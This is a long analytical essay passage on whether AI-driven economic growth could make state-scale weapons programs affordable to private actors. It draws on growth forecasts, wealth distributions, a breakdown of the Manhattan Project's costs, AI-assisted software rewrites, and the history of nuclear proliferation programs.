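Available energy and land would let output grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Materials seem more limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in energy from solar panels would need 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and suspected deposits, but they expect miners to turn to lower-grade ore or engineers to find substitutes. The speed of construction is a harder limit. China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year, with single years of around 15 per cent, so growth of 30 per cent would mean doubling the best rate on record across the whole world.

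Governments might also forbid or slow the change. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they could do so everywhere for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, they note, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported, but failed to keep its industrial secrets. They take more seriously the possibility that AI stays too unreliable to work without supervision. They concede that explosive growth might well not happen if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and σ were about a third. They think no single objection is likely to prevent explosive growth, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

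### Measured growth and recent forecasts

None of this acceleration is visible yet. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the official figures in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in AI and software helped, as Brown (2026) notes in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, but the rate in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2 per cent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average since 1947 as 3.1 per cent and notes that companies bought much of their AI equipment abroad, so the investment added less to American output than its size suggests. A running estimate for the fourth quarter in Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, is 2.9 per cent.

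The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1 per cent in 2026, down from 3.5 per cent in 2025 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects of AI on American productivity so far and attribute the recent pickup in productivity to factors older than generative AI.

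Shulman explains the delay by noting that ten million advanced chips a year, each doing about as much computation as a brain, add little to eight billion human brains. The historical record favours the sceptics. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, engines, antibiotics and a roughly hundred-million-fold rise in the computing power of an ordinary desktop computer. None of those inventions could replace workers in general, though, so the record is weaker evidence about a technology that could.

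Economists' forecasts for the coming decades mostly stay near that record. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow 2.5 per cent a year. They also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. In that scenario, the economists expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050.

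In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are enthusiastic about AI's abilities but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent for advanced economies. They are responding to people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for the United States. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 per cent.

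| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Karger and colleagues, median forecast for the United States | 93 |
| 3.1% | International Monetary Fund, world in 2026 | 75 |
| 3.5% | Karger and colleagues, economists' forecast with rapid AI progress | 67 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas, advanced economies | 47–59 |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 16 |
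| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth | 9 |

The economists' central forecasts put a tenfold rise in wealth about half a century away or more. The faster rates come from scenarios and models not yet tested in any economy, but they deserve some weight because the economists are also guessing. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so the arrival of better AI will not by itself resolve that disagreement.

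AI could still be dangerous if growth is slow. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one essential link. Such an attacker would need capable AI but not great wealth.

### Who would own the output

Whether growth in total output makes a small group richer depends on how the income is divided. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030. The share going to owners of capital rises from 40 to 55 per cent, so their income grows by more than a third on top of the growth in output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes and the owners' share rises to 100 per cent if machines eventually do everything, but if some tasks always need people, growth stays low in the long run and nearly all income ends up with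 workers. Most people would therefore share in the fastest growth only if they owned capital or their governments redistributed the gains.

The number of private actors who could pay for a weapons program also depends on how wealth is distributed. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. But that tenth is more than ten million households, most of which could not come close to paying for a weapons program, and the forecast doesn't separate out the share that would go to the few at the very top.

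The gains could also go mainly to a few states. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries now account for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April, and that the United States and China make up more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that authoritarian governments might expand their industry fastest, because they can force more of its output to be reinvested. If governments taxed or owned most of the new machines, private actors would not become rich enough to fund state-scale weapons programs, however fast the economy grew.

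### Who could pay now

Some private actors already spend or commit sums on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost 20 to 30 billion dollars when adjusted for changes in prices or wages. Annual reports for 2024 show that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about 49 billion dollars on research and development and Meta about 44 billion, each more than the United States spent on the bomb in the whole war. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about 895 billion dollars in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments are 30 to 45 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

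Private fortunes have reached the same scale. Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025, with a combined wealth of $16.1 trillion. Fifteen had at least $100 billion each, and the richest, Elon Musk, had an estimated $342 billion. A few dozen people each had enough wealth on paper to pay for the wartime project.

Owners can spend much less of this money as they like. Anthropic's commitments are promises to suppliers, and the company had revenue of 17 billion dollars and an operating loss in the quarter before the filing, so it will have to meet them from future sales or from investors. Alphabet's research budget pays for staff and projects that its managers, auditors and shareholders expect to see. A founder whose fortune is mostly shares can still raise tens of billions, as Musk did in 2022 to buy Twitter for 44 billion dollars. But he could not have raised the money secretly, because he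 needed banks and co-investors and sold Tesla shares, and American law requires company insiders to report such sales within two business days.

An owner who wanted to avoid notice would have to keep the program small compared with the owner's other spending. Suppose, for illustration, that a company could hide 1 per cent of its research spending. At Alphabet's 2024 rate, that would be about 2 billion dollars over four years. To hide 20 to 30 billion, the company would have to grow 10 to 15 times larger, which would take about 78 to 92 years at 3 per cent a year or 9 to 10 years at 30 per cent, if the program's price stays the same. With explosive growth, companies might therefore be able to hide in their accounts a sum that they can now spend only openly, though the plant itself would be harder to hide.

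### How many more could pay

Large firms, like large fortunes, roughly follow a Pareto distribution, so the number of actors with more than a sum C is

N(C) = k C^(−a)

where k is a constant and a is the exponent. A tenfold fall in a program's relative cost has the same effect as a tenfold fall in C, so it multiplies the number able to pay by 10^a. That is about 13 if a is 1.1 and about 32 if a is 1.5. The number rises more than tenfold because there are so many more moderately large fortunes than enormous ones.

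*The Forbes 400 and the Pareto wealth distribution* (Klass et al., 2006) found an average Pareto exponent a of 1.49 for the richest Americans between 1988 and 2003. Forbes's 2025 count suggests a lower value worldwide. About one billionaire in 200 had at least 100 billion dollars, a hundred times the minimum for the list, which gives an exponent of 1.15. The average fortune on the list gives 1.23. *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2001) found about 1.06 for American firms, though it measured size by employees rather than budget. With these values, a tenfold fall in relative cost would multiply the number of people or firms able to pay by 11 to 31.

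The distribution of the gains matters more than the exact exponent. A program costing 30 billion dollars would take less than a third of any fortune above 100 billion, and 15 people had that much in 2025. If every fortune on the list grew tenfold, about 210 people would have that much (taking a as 1.15), though many of them would have to make a large sacrifice to pay for the program. If the same total gain went entirely to the 15 already at the top, nobody would join them, but each would have nearly 10 trillion dollars. The program would then cost only 0.3 per cent of each fortune, and the spending would be much easier to hide.

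Bostrom's statistical argument is that among many capable actors, somebody will want to cause a catastrophe. The argument gets stronger as the number of capable actors grows, and 210 people are still very few. For the number of people who could afford the program to rise from 15 to a million, fortunes would have to grow about 16,000-fold, which takes around 37 years at 30 per cent a year and more than 300 at 3 per cent. These figures are rough because they extend a pattern found among billionaires to people who now have only a few million dollars. They also assume that the program will still cost $30 billion decades from now, when nearly all other prices will have changed.

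## Which costs of a weapons program would fall

A weapons program pays for buildings, materials, electricity and many kinds of work, and AI would affect some of these prices more than others. The second premise of the growth argument, that the price of a program will not rise as fast as private wealth, therefore depends on how much of the total cost goes to each.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

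Brookings and Wellerstein both break down the Manhattan Project's spending by site, using the official history by Hewlett and Anderson.

| Site or item | Million dollars to the end of 1945 | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | Uranium enrichment |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | Plutonium production |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% | Raw materials, mostly uranium |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | Bomb design |
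| Research and development | 70 | 4% | Other research |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | Administration |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | A reserve material, little used in the war |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on plants for making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that power the explosion. Two of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge together took more than half of the budget. The material in the Hiroshima bomb cost well over a billion dollars, as Wellerstein notes elsewhere, while the bomb's whole weight in gold would have cost five or six million. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to make the bomb but could not have made it alone.

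The project's spending on each kind of cost is harder to work out, because the accounts sort spending by site. Research, taken as Los Alamos plus the separate research line, comes to 7.6 per cent of the total, or 9 per cent with the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge. Hewlett and Anderson also divide each item into "plant" and "operations" without defining the terms. Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and large purchases, while operations means wages, electricity and other daily costs. On that reading, about 70 per cent of the research money went on buildings and equipment, and the running costs of research, including the scientists' pay, were 2.3 per cent of total spending. Plant outside research took 68 per cent of the total, and the remaining quarter went on running the factories and buying most of the raw materials.

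Electricity is somewhere in that last quarter. Records found by the physicist Cameron Reed suggest that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of all American electricity. Wellerstein cites these records and thinks the popular figure of one-seventh is much too high. The cost breakdown doesn't list testing or secrecy separately.

Most of the money went to physical work, so how far costs would fall depends heavily on whether AI can do only desk work or can also run capable robots. The table shows the likely direction of each cost in both cases. Some of the cost shares overlap.

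| Cost | Share of the Manhattan Project | AI does desk work only | AI also runs capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 8% | Falls, except for experiments | Falls further |
| Plant | 68% | Design gets cheaper, construction hardly does | Falls a long way |
| Materials | 5% | Little change | Falls, unless law restricts the supply |
| Energy | Part of the running costs | Little change | Falls as power stations get cheaper to build |
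| Skilled labour | Spread over every item | Falls for desk work | Falls, except where only people can do the job |
| Testing | Not known | Little change | Falls, but tests still take time |
| Secrecy | Not known | Fewer people need to know | Large plants remain hard to hide |

### Cheap research and cheap construction

Suppose that research makes up a share s of a program's price. If research becomes f times cheaper and everything else g times cheaper, the price of the whole program falls by a factor of

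1 / (s/f + (1 − s)/g)

80,000 Hours sums up Shulman's picture of advanced AI as a world where one cent of electricity buys research that would cost hundreds of dollars today. If research is 8 per cent of a weapons program's cost, making it practically free would cut the total by at most 8 per cent. A program priced at 30 billion dollars would still cost 27.6 billion, and an actor whose wealth grew by 3 per cent a year could gain as much by waiting three years. If research stayed at its old price and everything else became ten times cheaper, the total would fall 5.8-fold, to about 5.2 billion dollars. The same actor would have to wait about 60 years to gain that much from growth.

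| Research share of the bill | Research free, the rest unchanged | The rest ten times cheaper, research unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.1 times cheaper | 5.8 times cheaper |
| 21% | 1.3 times cheaper | 3.5 times cheaper |
| 50% | 2 times cheaper | 1.8 times cheaper |
| 80% | 5 times cheaper | 1.2 times cheaper |
| 95% | 20 times cheaper | 1.05 times cheaper |

Research would probably take a larger share of spending for a later country or firm than the American accounts show. Brodie expected a follower to choose one production process, whereas the Americans had pursued several. Without Oak Ridge and the heavy water plants, the American program would have cost about 674 million dollars, of which research was 21 per cent. This figure is rough because some of the research and materials served Oak Ridge, and a follower could have skipped research that the Americans had already published.

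AI limited to desk work could also save money outside the laboratories, because engineers, buyers and managers worked on the factories too. If it did a tenth of the non-research work at no cost, the total saving would rise from 8 to 17 per cent, leaving about five-sixths of the cost to be paid.

If AI made only research cheaper, the total cost would therefore fall little for programs that spend mostly on industrial plant, but it could fall a great deal for those that spend mostly on research. When materials are cheap, Wellerstein remarks, "knowledge becomes everything", which is why computer viruses are far more common than atomic bombs. If research made up 95 per cent of a program's cost, making it free would cut the total to a twentieth, provided that AI could do everything the researchers did, including work that relied on skills learned by practice.

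### Large projects that became cheaper

SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 rocket for about 300 million dollars, after spending 90 million on the smaller Falcon 1. NASA verified both figures, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. In late 2010, NASA had entered the Falcon 9's specifications into its own cost model. The model predicted a cost of 3.98 billion dollars for a traditional government program and 1.7 billion for a more commercial one, according to NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). SpaceX spent about a tenth of the first estimate on both rockets combined.

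That tenfold saving is probably an overestimate. NASA staff later visited SpaceX and corrected the model's inputs, partly because the company had reused more of Falcon 1 and bought more standard parts than they had assumed. The estimate for a traditional contract then fell to 1.38 billion dollars, even though it now covered two test rockets instead of one. The estimate for a fixed-price contract was 443 million dollars, close to what SpaceX had spent. A traditional program would therefore have cost about 3.5 times what SpaceX spent.

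SpaceX attributed its low costs to a small workforce, few layers of management and little outsourcing. It estimated that outsourcing a dollar's worth of work cost three to five dollars, because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. NASA did not analyse the difference in detail, so nobody has established how much each factor contributed. SpaceX's explanation suggests that a private builder might undercut a government's price severalfold through better organisation alone. But SpaceX is one of the successes, and Rocketplane Kistler, which NASA funded under the same program, never finished its vehicle.

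The cost of genome sequencing has fallen much further. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the first human genome cost between 500 million and a billion dollars to sequence. A second would have cost about 50 million in 2003 with the methods of the time. That saving of tenfold or more came from the experience, maps and equipment left over from the first attempt, not from new machines. New machines came into use around 2008, and by late 2015 the price was below 1,500 dollars. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives 95 million dollars for 2001 and about 500 for 2022, a fall of roughly 44 per cent a year.

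NHGRI's curve counts labour, supplies and the sequencing machines, but excludes the development of the technology, quality control and most of the later analysis. Since 2008 it has assumed that laboratories can compare each new genome with an existing one. The curve therefore shows the cost of sequencing one more genome for somebody who can use technology and data that others have already paid to develop.

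A newcomer can get that low price because companies compete to sell sequencing machines and services to thousands of laboratories, whereas nobody sells complete bomb factories this way. Wellerstein notes that the United States deliberately kept atomic energy out of the free market after the war. It later relaxed the rules to encourage nuclear power, but many restrictions remain. Sequencing is therefore a better guide to the future price of equipment with many peaceful buyers than to the price of facilities that governments keep off the market.

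The most recent examples come from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the AI was about 33 times faster. The saving in money was smaller. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the AI did the job for about a fifth of the price.

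GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub, the engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the AI bill was about $120,000 and Toub spent roughly three weeks of working time on the project. Toub thinks a whole team would once have taken a year or two. GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs.

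Both teams were copying a program that already worked. Sumner could run Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and have the AI correct the new code until it passed them all. Nineteen faults still got through. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit AI agents because the old program serves as the specification, whereas people building something new often have to work out what they want by trial and error.

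Someone building a first weapon has no working example to compare it with. The official American account of 1945 described the physics, much of which physicists already knew. It left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering, which Wellerstein calls the really hard part. AI could speed up the design of a plant, but the builder would have to find many of the mistakes by building and running it.

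### When checking becomes the main cost

Studies published in 2026 found that AI speeds up some stages of a project much more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. Yet developers who used AI started only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases, as MIT Sloan reports. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

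They attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25 in Jones and Tonetti's formula, if coding made up half the cost of software, unlimited free coding would raise output by only about 26 per cent.

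*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) identifies code review as one source of delay. In data from 718 firms, AI agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. AI may be able to relieve this bottleneck too. In the Bun project, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code for faults, while Sumner mostly monitored the process.

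Physical experiments are harder to speed up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to experiments and to checking results as computation and analysis get faster. Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. If a weapons program's researchers saved that much time, and research made up 8 per cent of the program's cost, the program would become less than 1.5 per cent cheaper.

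AI may eventually save far more time than this, because scientists still use it mainly for desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic ChatGPT users and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. But better AI would not remove the need for experiments. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost for free, with biomedical research, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

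A weapons program that relies heavily on industrial plants is more like biomedical research than mathematics, because it depends on physical experiments. Simulation can rule out bad designs before anyone builds them, which may save a great deal of money, but the builder still has to test the real equipment. Robots could make each test cheaper by building the equipment for less, but they could not shorten a test that has to run for months to show whether a machine wears out.

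### Costs that rise with wealth

Some costs of a weapons program may rise as the economy grows. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet. Four musicians take as long to play a piece by Schubert as they did in his day, so their productivity has not changed. Their pay has still risen, because otherwise musicians would leave for industries where higher productivity has raised wages. Live music therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

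The Baumol effect would apply to any part of a weapons program that only people could do. Suppose 95 per cent of a program's budget goes to work that machines make ten times cheaper, and the other 5 per cent pays specialists whose wages rise tenfold with the rest of the economy. Each 100 dollars of the original cost becomes 9.50 dollars for the machines' work and 50 dollars for the specialists. The total falls by a factor of only 1.7, and specialists now account for 84 per cent of it. If the payer's wealth has also grown tenfold, the program's cost relative to that wealth falls about 17-fold, compared with a hundredfold if machines could do everything.

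Nobody knows how much of the work would still be left to people, but Shulman thinks it would be little. He argues that robots could replace even nannies, who are often given as an example of workers who will always be human. A robot nanny could be available day and night, know more than the best teacher and cost almost nothing, so few parents would pay for a person. A weapons builder would have even less reason to insist on human workers. People would then do only the tasks that machines could not do well and those that the law reserved for humans.

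Legal limits can also keep prices high when production is cheap. Shulman notes that building restrictions in New York and San Francisco have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. He expects such limits to be relaxed when enough money is at stake, and points to the speed of construction in China and Dubai. That is plausible for houses and power stations. But governments have much stronger reasons to keep restricting fissile material, so it might stay scarce and expensive for a private builder long after ordinary metals had become cheap.

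Judging by military aircraft, weapons seem to get more expensive however productive the economy becomes. Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, observed that the price of a fighter had roughly quadrupled every ten years, and joked that at this rate the whole American defence budget of 2054 would buy a single aircraft. Prices have risen more slowly than that. A P-51 Mustang cost about 51,000 dollars in 1945, and an F-35A cost about 82 million in the early 2020s. The price rose about 1,600-fold, or about 10 per cent a year, whereas quadrupling every ten years would have meant a rise of about 50,000-fold. But the American economy grew only about 120-fold in money terms over the same period, so a fighter still became about 13 times more expensive relative to the economy.

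This price comparison is weaker evidence against the growth argument than it looks, because the two aircraft are very different. Air forces pay for stealth, sensors and software because they have to defeat their rivals' newest aircraft. The price of a weapon of fixed quality may well fall while the price of the best one rises. The price of an F-35A, for example, fell from more than 200 million dollars in the first batch to around 80 million as production grew. Someone who wanted only one crude weapon would not have to keep up with rivals. Augustine's law would matter more to a private actor who had to get the weapon past modern defences.

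### The extra cost of secrecy

SpaceX could advertise for engineers, buy standard parts, test its rockets in public and take money from NASA. A private group building a forbidden weapon could do none of this openly. It would have to buy through intermediaries or make parts itself, and pay people enough to accept the risk of prison. It could hardly sue a supplier who cheated it or insure its plant. SpaceX's experience suggests that making parts in-house can save money, but SpaceX could buy the metal and machine tools on an open market.

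Secrecy also makes mistakes more expensive. Telling each team only what it needs to know makes leaks less damaging, but it also makes teams less likely to notice that their work will not fit with the rest of the project. Outside experts cannot review the design. Checking was the slowest stage in the open software projects that Chen and Stratton studied, and a secret project would have fewer people to do it.

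The Manhattan Project paid some of these costs, although the accounts do not separate them. It built its main sites in remote places, partly for security, and had to provide housing, roads and utilities there. The headquarters and central utilities at Oak Ridge cost 156 million dollars, more than Los Alamos and the separate budget line for research together. Any project of that size would have needed some of this spending, so secrecy explains only part of the figure. The project also ran its own secret patent system, for which officers went through more than 8,500 technical reports and 6,300 notebooks, by Wellerstein's count. A private builder would also have to hide from the police and the courts.

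A builder also has to allow for the chance of losing everything. Let m be the extra cost of working in secret, as a fraction of the open price C, and let q be the chance that the authorities stop an attempt after the builder has spent all the money. The average spending for each successful program is then

C (1 + m) / (1 − q)

If secrecy adds half to the price of a program and the authorities stop half of all attempts, each success costs on average three times what an open program would. That would cut the 5.8-fold saving from making everything except research ten times cheaper to about 1.9-fold. These values are illustrative, since no private group has completed such a program. An actor who can afford only one attempt would care little about the average and might accept an even chance of failure.

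AI could make some of this secrecy cheaper. If a few people and many AI agents can do what once took a large team, there are fewer salaries to pay and fewer people who might talk. A company that rents out an AI system might notice what a group was using it for, because the system would run on the company's computers. The group could avoid this by running a freely available model on its own machines, though these models are some months behind the best. A program that consists mostly of research might have little to hide beyond a small staff and a room of computers. A program like the Manhattan Project would still need factories, which would remain expensive to hide even if robots built them cheaply.

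## Whether money is what has held states back

The third premise is that money is a main constraint on state-scale programs. The history of nuclear weapons is the best available test. World output has grown more than tenfold since 1950, so if cost had been the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons, they should have spread as governments got richer.

By a rough calculation, about 12 countries could pay for a Manhattan Project today with no more than 0.4 per cent of their output a year, the American share in the peak year. About 22, counting Taiwan, could do it with no more than 1 per cent. The project cost about 30 billion dollars at 2012 wages, or 7.5 billion a year over four years. That is 0.4 per cent of a GDP of about 1.9 trillion dollars, or 1 per cent of a GDP of 750 billion. The counts use the International Monetary Fund's GDP estimates for 2025. Inflation since 2012 would raise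 the cost towards 40 billion, which would cut the counts to about nine and 20.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and six of them are above both lines: the United States, China, India, Britain, France and Russia. Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada, Brazil and Spain are also above both lines but have no nuclear weapons. Nor do any of the ten countries between the lines, such as South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. The other three nuclear states, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, are below both lines. North Korea's economic output is probably around 30 billion dollars a year, so a Manhattan Project at the American price would have taken a quarter of that each year for four years.

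*Bombs and Dollars* (2017), by the analyst Joshua Pollack on Arms Control Wonk, makes a similar comparison of each state's national output in the year it first tested a nuclear device or could have done so. In 1990 dollars, output ranges from $1.64 trillion for the United States in 1945 down to $16.8 billion for Israel in 1967, with North Korea at $25.3 billion in 2006. Pollack uses total output because a government can draw on the whole economy for one central project. India and China therefore rank near the top, although they were very poor per person. He concludes that resource levels "are not the key".

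The 30 billion dollars the Americans spent, in 2012 prices, is about 19 billion in 1990 prices, more than Israel's entire output in 1967. If Israel had spent 1 per cent of that output every year for a decade, the total would have been 1.7 billion, less than a tenth of the American figure. Small states must therefore have spent far less than the Americans. Pollack's list includes only states that succeeded, so it can't show how many poor states never tried because of the cost. It does suggest that the cost of entry for a follower is low enough to matter for private actors. Israel's 1967 output was worth about 36 billion dollars in 2024 prices, less than the 49 billion Alphabet spent on research in 2024.

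### Five programs compared

George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has studied why nuclear programs succeed or fail, quotes the remark in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* as typical of a belief that he thinks the record contradicts. The durations below are Hymans's and run from the decision to build a bomb to the first working weapon or the end of the attempt.

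| Country | Start | Years | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | About 800 million rand, or 250 million dollars at the 1993 exchange rate | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | No published total | Has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | 1.1 to 1.6 billion dollars | Has nuclear weapons |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | About 1 billion dollars; some estimates are up to ten times higher | No weapon |
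| Libya | 1970 | 33 | About 100 million dollars for foreign equipment; total unknown | No weapon |

The costs are much less certain than the results. South Africa's figure comes from President F. W. de Klerk, who disclosed the program in 1993, after it had ended. The dollar figure would be higher if converted at the exchange rates of the years when the money was spent. North Korea's figure comes from South Korean researchers, who had to guess what labour and materials cost in an economy without market prices. Nobody outside these governments has audited the accounts, and it is seldom clear how much civilian nuclear spending each total includes.

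Even if these estimates are off severalfold, spending more did not reliably produce better results. Iraq spent perhaps four times as much as South Africa but, according to Hymans, had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched, when war ended the program in 1991. The former inspector Robert Kelley called it a spectacular failure and probably one of the most expensive industrial undertakings in history for the amount of material it produced. Libya bought a complete enrichment plant and a bomb design from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had helped his own country get the bomb. Inspectors who came to collect the equipment after Libya gave up its program in 2003 found much of it still in packing crates.

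### Why later programs did worse

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts 17 states that firmly decided to build a nuclear explosive. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three succeeded, after about 17 years on average; six ended without a weapon; and Iran's was unresolved when he wrote.

Most experts had expected the opposite. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would be able to make bombs easily, and in 1982 that some organisation other than a government might have a few by the end of the century. The novelist Tom Clancy came closest to the growth argument, as he thought a sufficiently wealthy individual could produce a hydrogen bomb in five to ten years. The political scientist Graham Allison cited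 him in a book on nuclear terrorism, but Hymans cautions against treating Clancy as an authority on the subject.

The averages depend on dates that scholars dispute. Hymans treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and counts from its 2009 test, and many scholars would date Pakistan's first weapon to the 1980s. Using 2006 for North Korea and 1985 for Pakistan lowers the later average from 17 years to about 15, still twice the early one. But the later average covers only three successful projects, and South Africa's took five years, less than the typical early project, so Pakistan and North Korea account for the whole slowdown among the successes.

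The fall in the success rate is harder to dismiss. If chance alone had decided which ten of the seventeen projects succeeded, all seven early ones would have succeeded about six times in a thousand. But that figure depends on which projects are counted. Hymans leaves out states that he thinks only explored the idea, among them Nazi Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and, later, Taiwan. If those four are counted as failures, seven of ten projects succeeded before 1970 and three of eleven afterwards, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time. Later projects probably did do worse, though luck and classification could still explain the difference.

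A shortage of money does not explain the decline. Hymans reports that the states that failed started their projects with a considerably higher average income per person than the states that succeeded. Inexperience does not explain it either, since most of the later states had already run a research reactor for years, while the first three started from nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a more plausible explanation, but projects were already floundering in the 1970s and 1980s, when its inspections were still weak. They remained weak until the early 1990s, as the discovery of Iraq's large secret program showed.

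Hymans's own explanation is how the programs were managed. A bomb program needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to do exacting work for years, and they do it well when they control their own work and believe in the goal. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he distinguishes "legal-rational" states, where rules discourage politicians from meddling in technical decisions, from "neopatrimonial" ones, where a single strong leader can overrule anyone. Neopatrimonial leaders set impossible deadlines, promote flatterers and divide their staff, and the more they want the bomb, the more they interfere. Most of the early projects were in legal-rational states, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

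China looks like a counterexample because it was poor, isolated and under Mao's personal rule, yet tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise above political loyalty. If Nie had been merely competent, the bomb would not have been ready before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, when China sent some of its best scientists to work on pig farms. In Iraq, by contrast, engineers began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, but lost it under years of distrustful and domineering leadership.

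The explanation is plausible but difficult to test. Hymans claims only that badly governed states usually take longer and fail more often, so neither China's quick success nor North Korea's slow one refutes him. It is also easy to credit good management after a project has succeeded. Libya's unopened crates are better evidence than the averages, because Libya had already bought the equipment and still did not build the plant.

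Hymans concludes that if states find it so hard to build the bomb, people should be very sceptical that terrorist groups could easily do so. This argument fits a group that obeys one leader, but it fits a large engineering company much less well, because such a company may be better run than most governments. The company would lack the nationalism that Hymans thinks motivated the scientists in the successful programs, and it would have trouble keeping staff who disapproved. Yugoslavia had this trouble after President Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1974. Many of them had trained in the West, where they learned that leading scientists found nuclear weapons loathsome and that better careers were open to them abroad. Thousands of scientists and engineers left the country, and the program withered.

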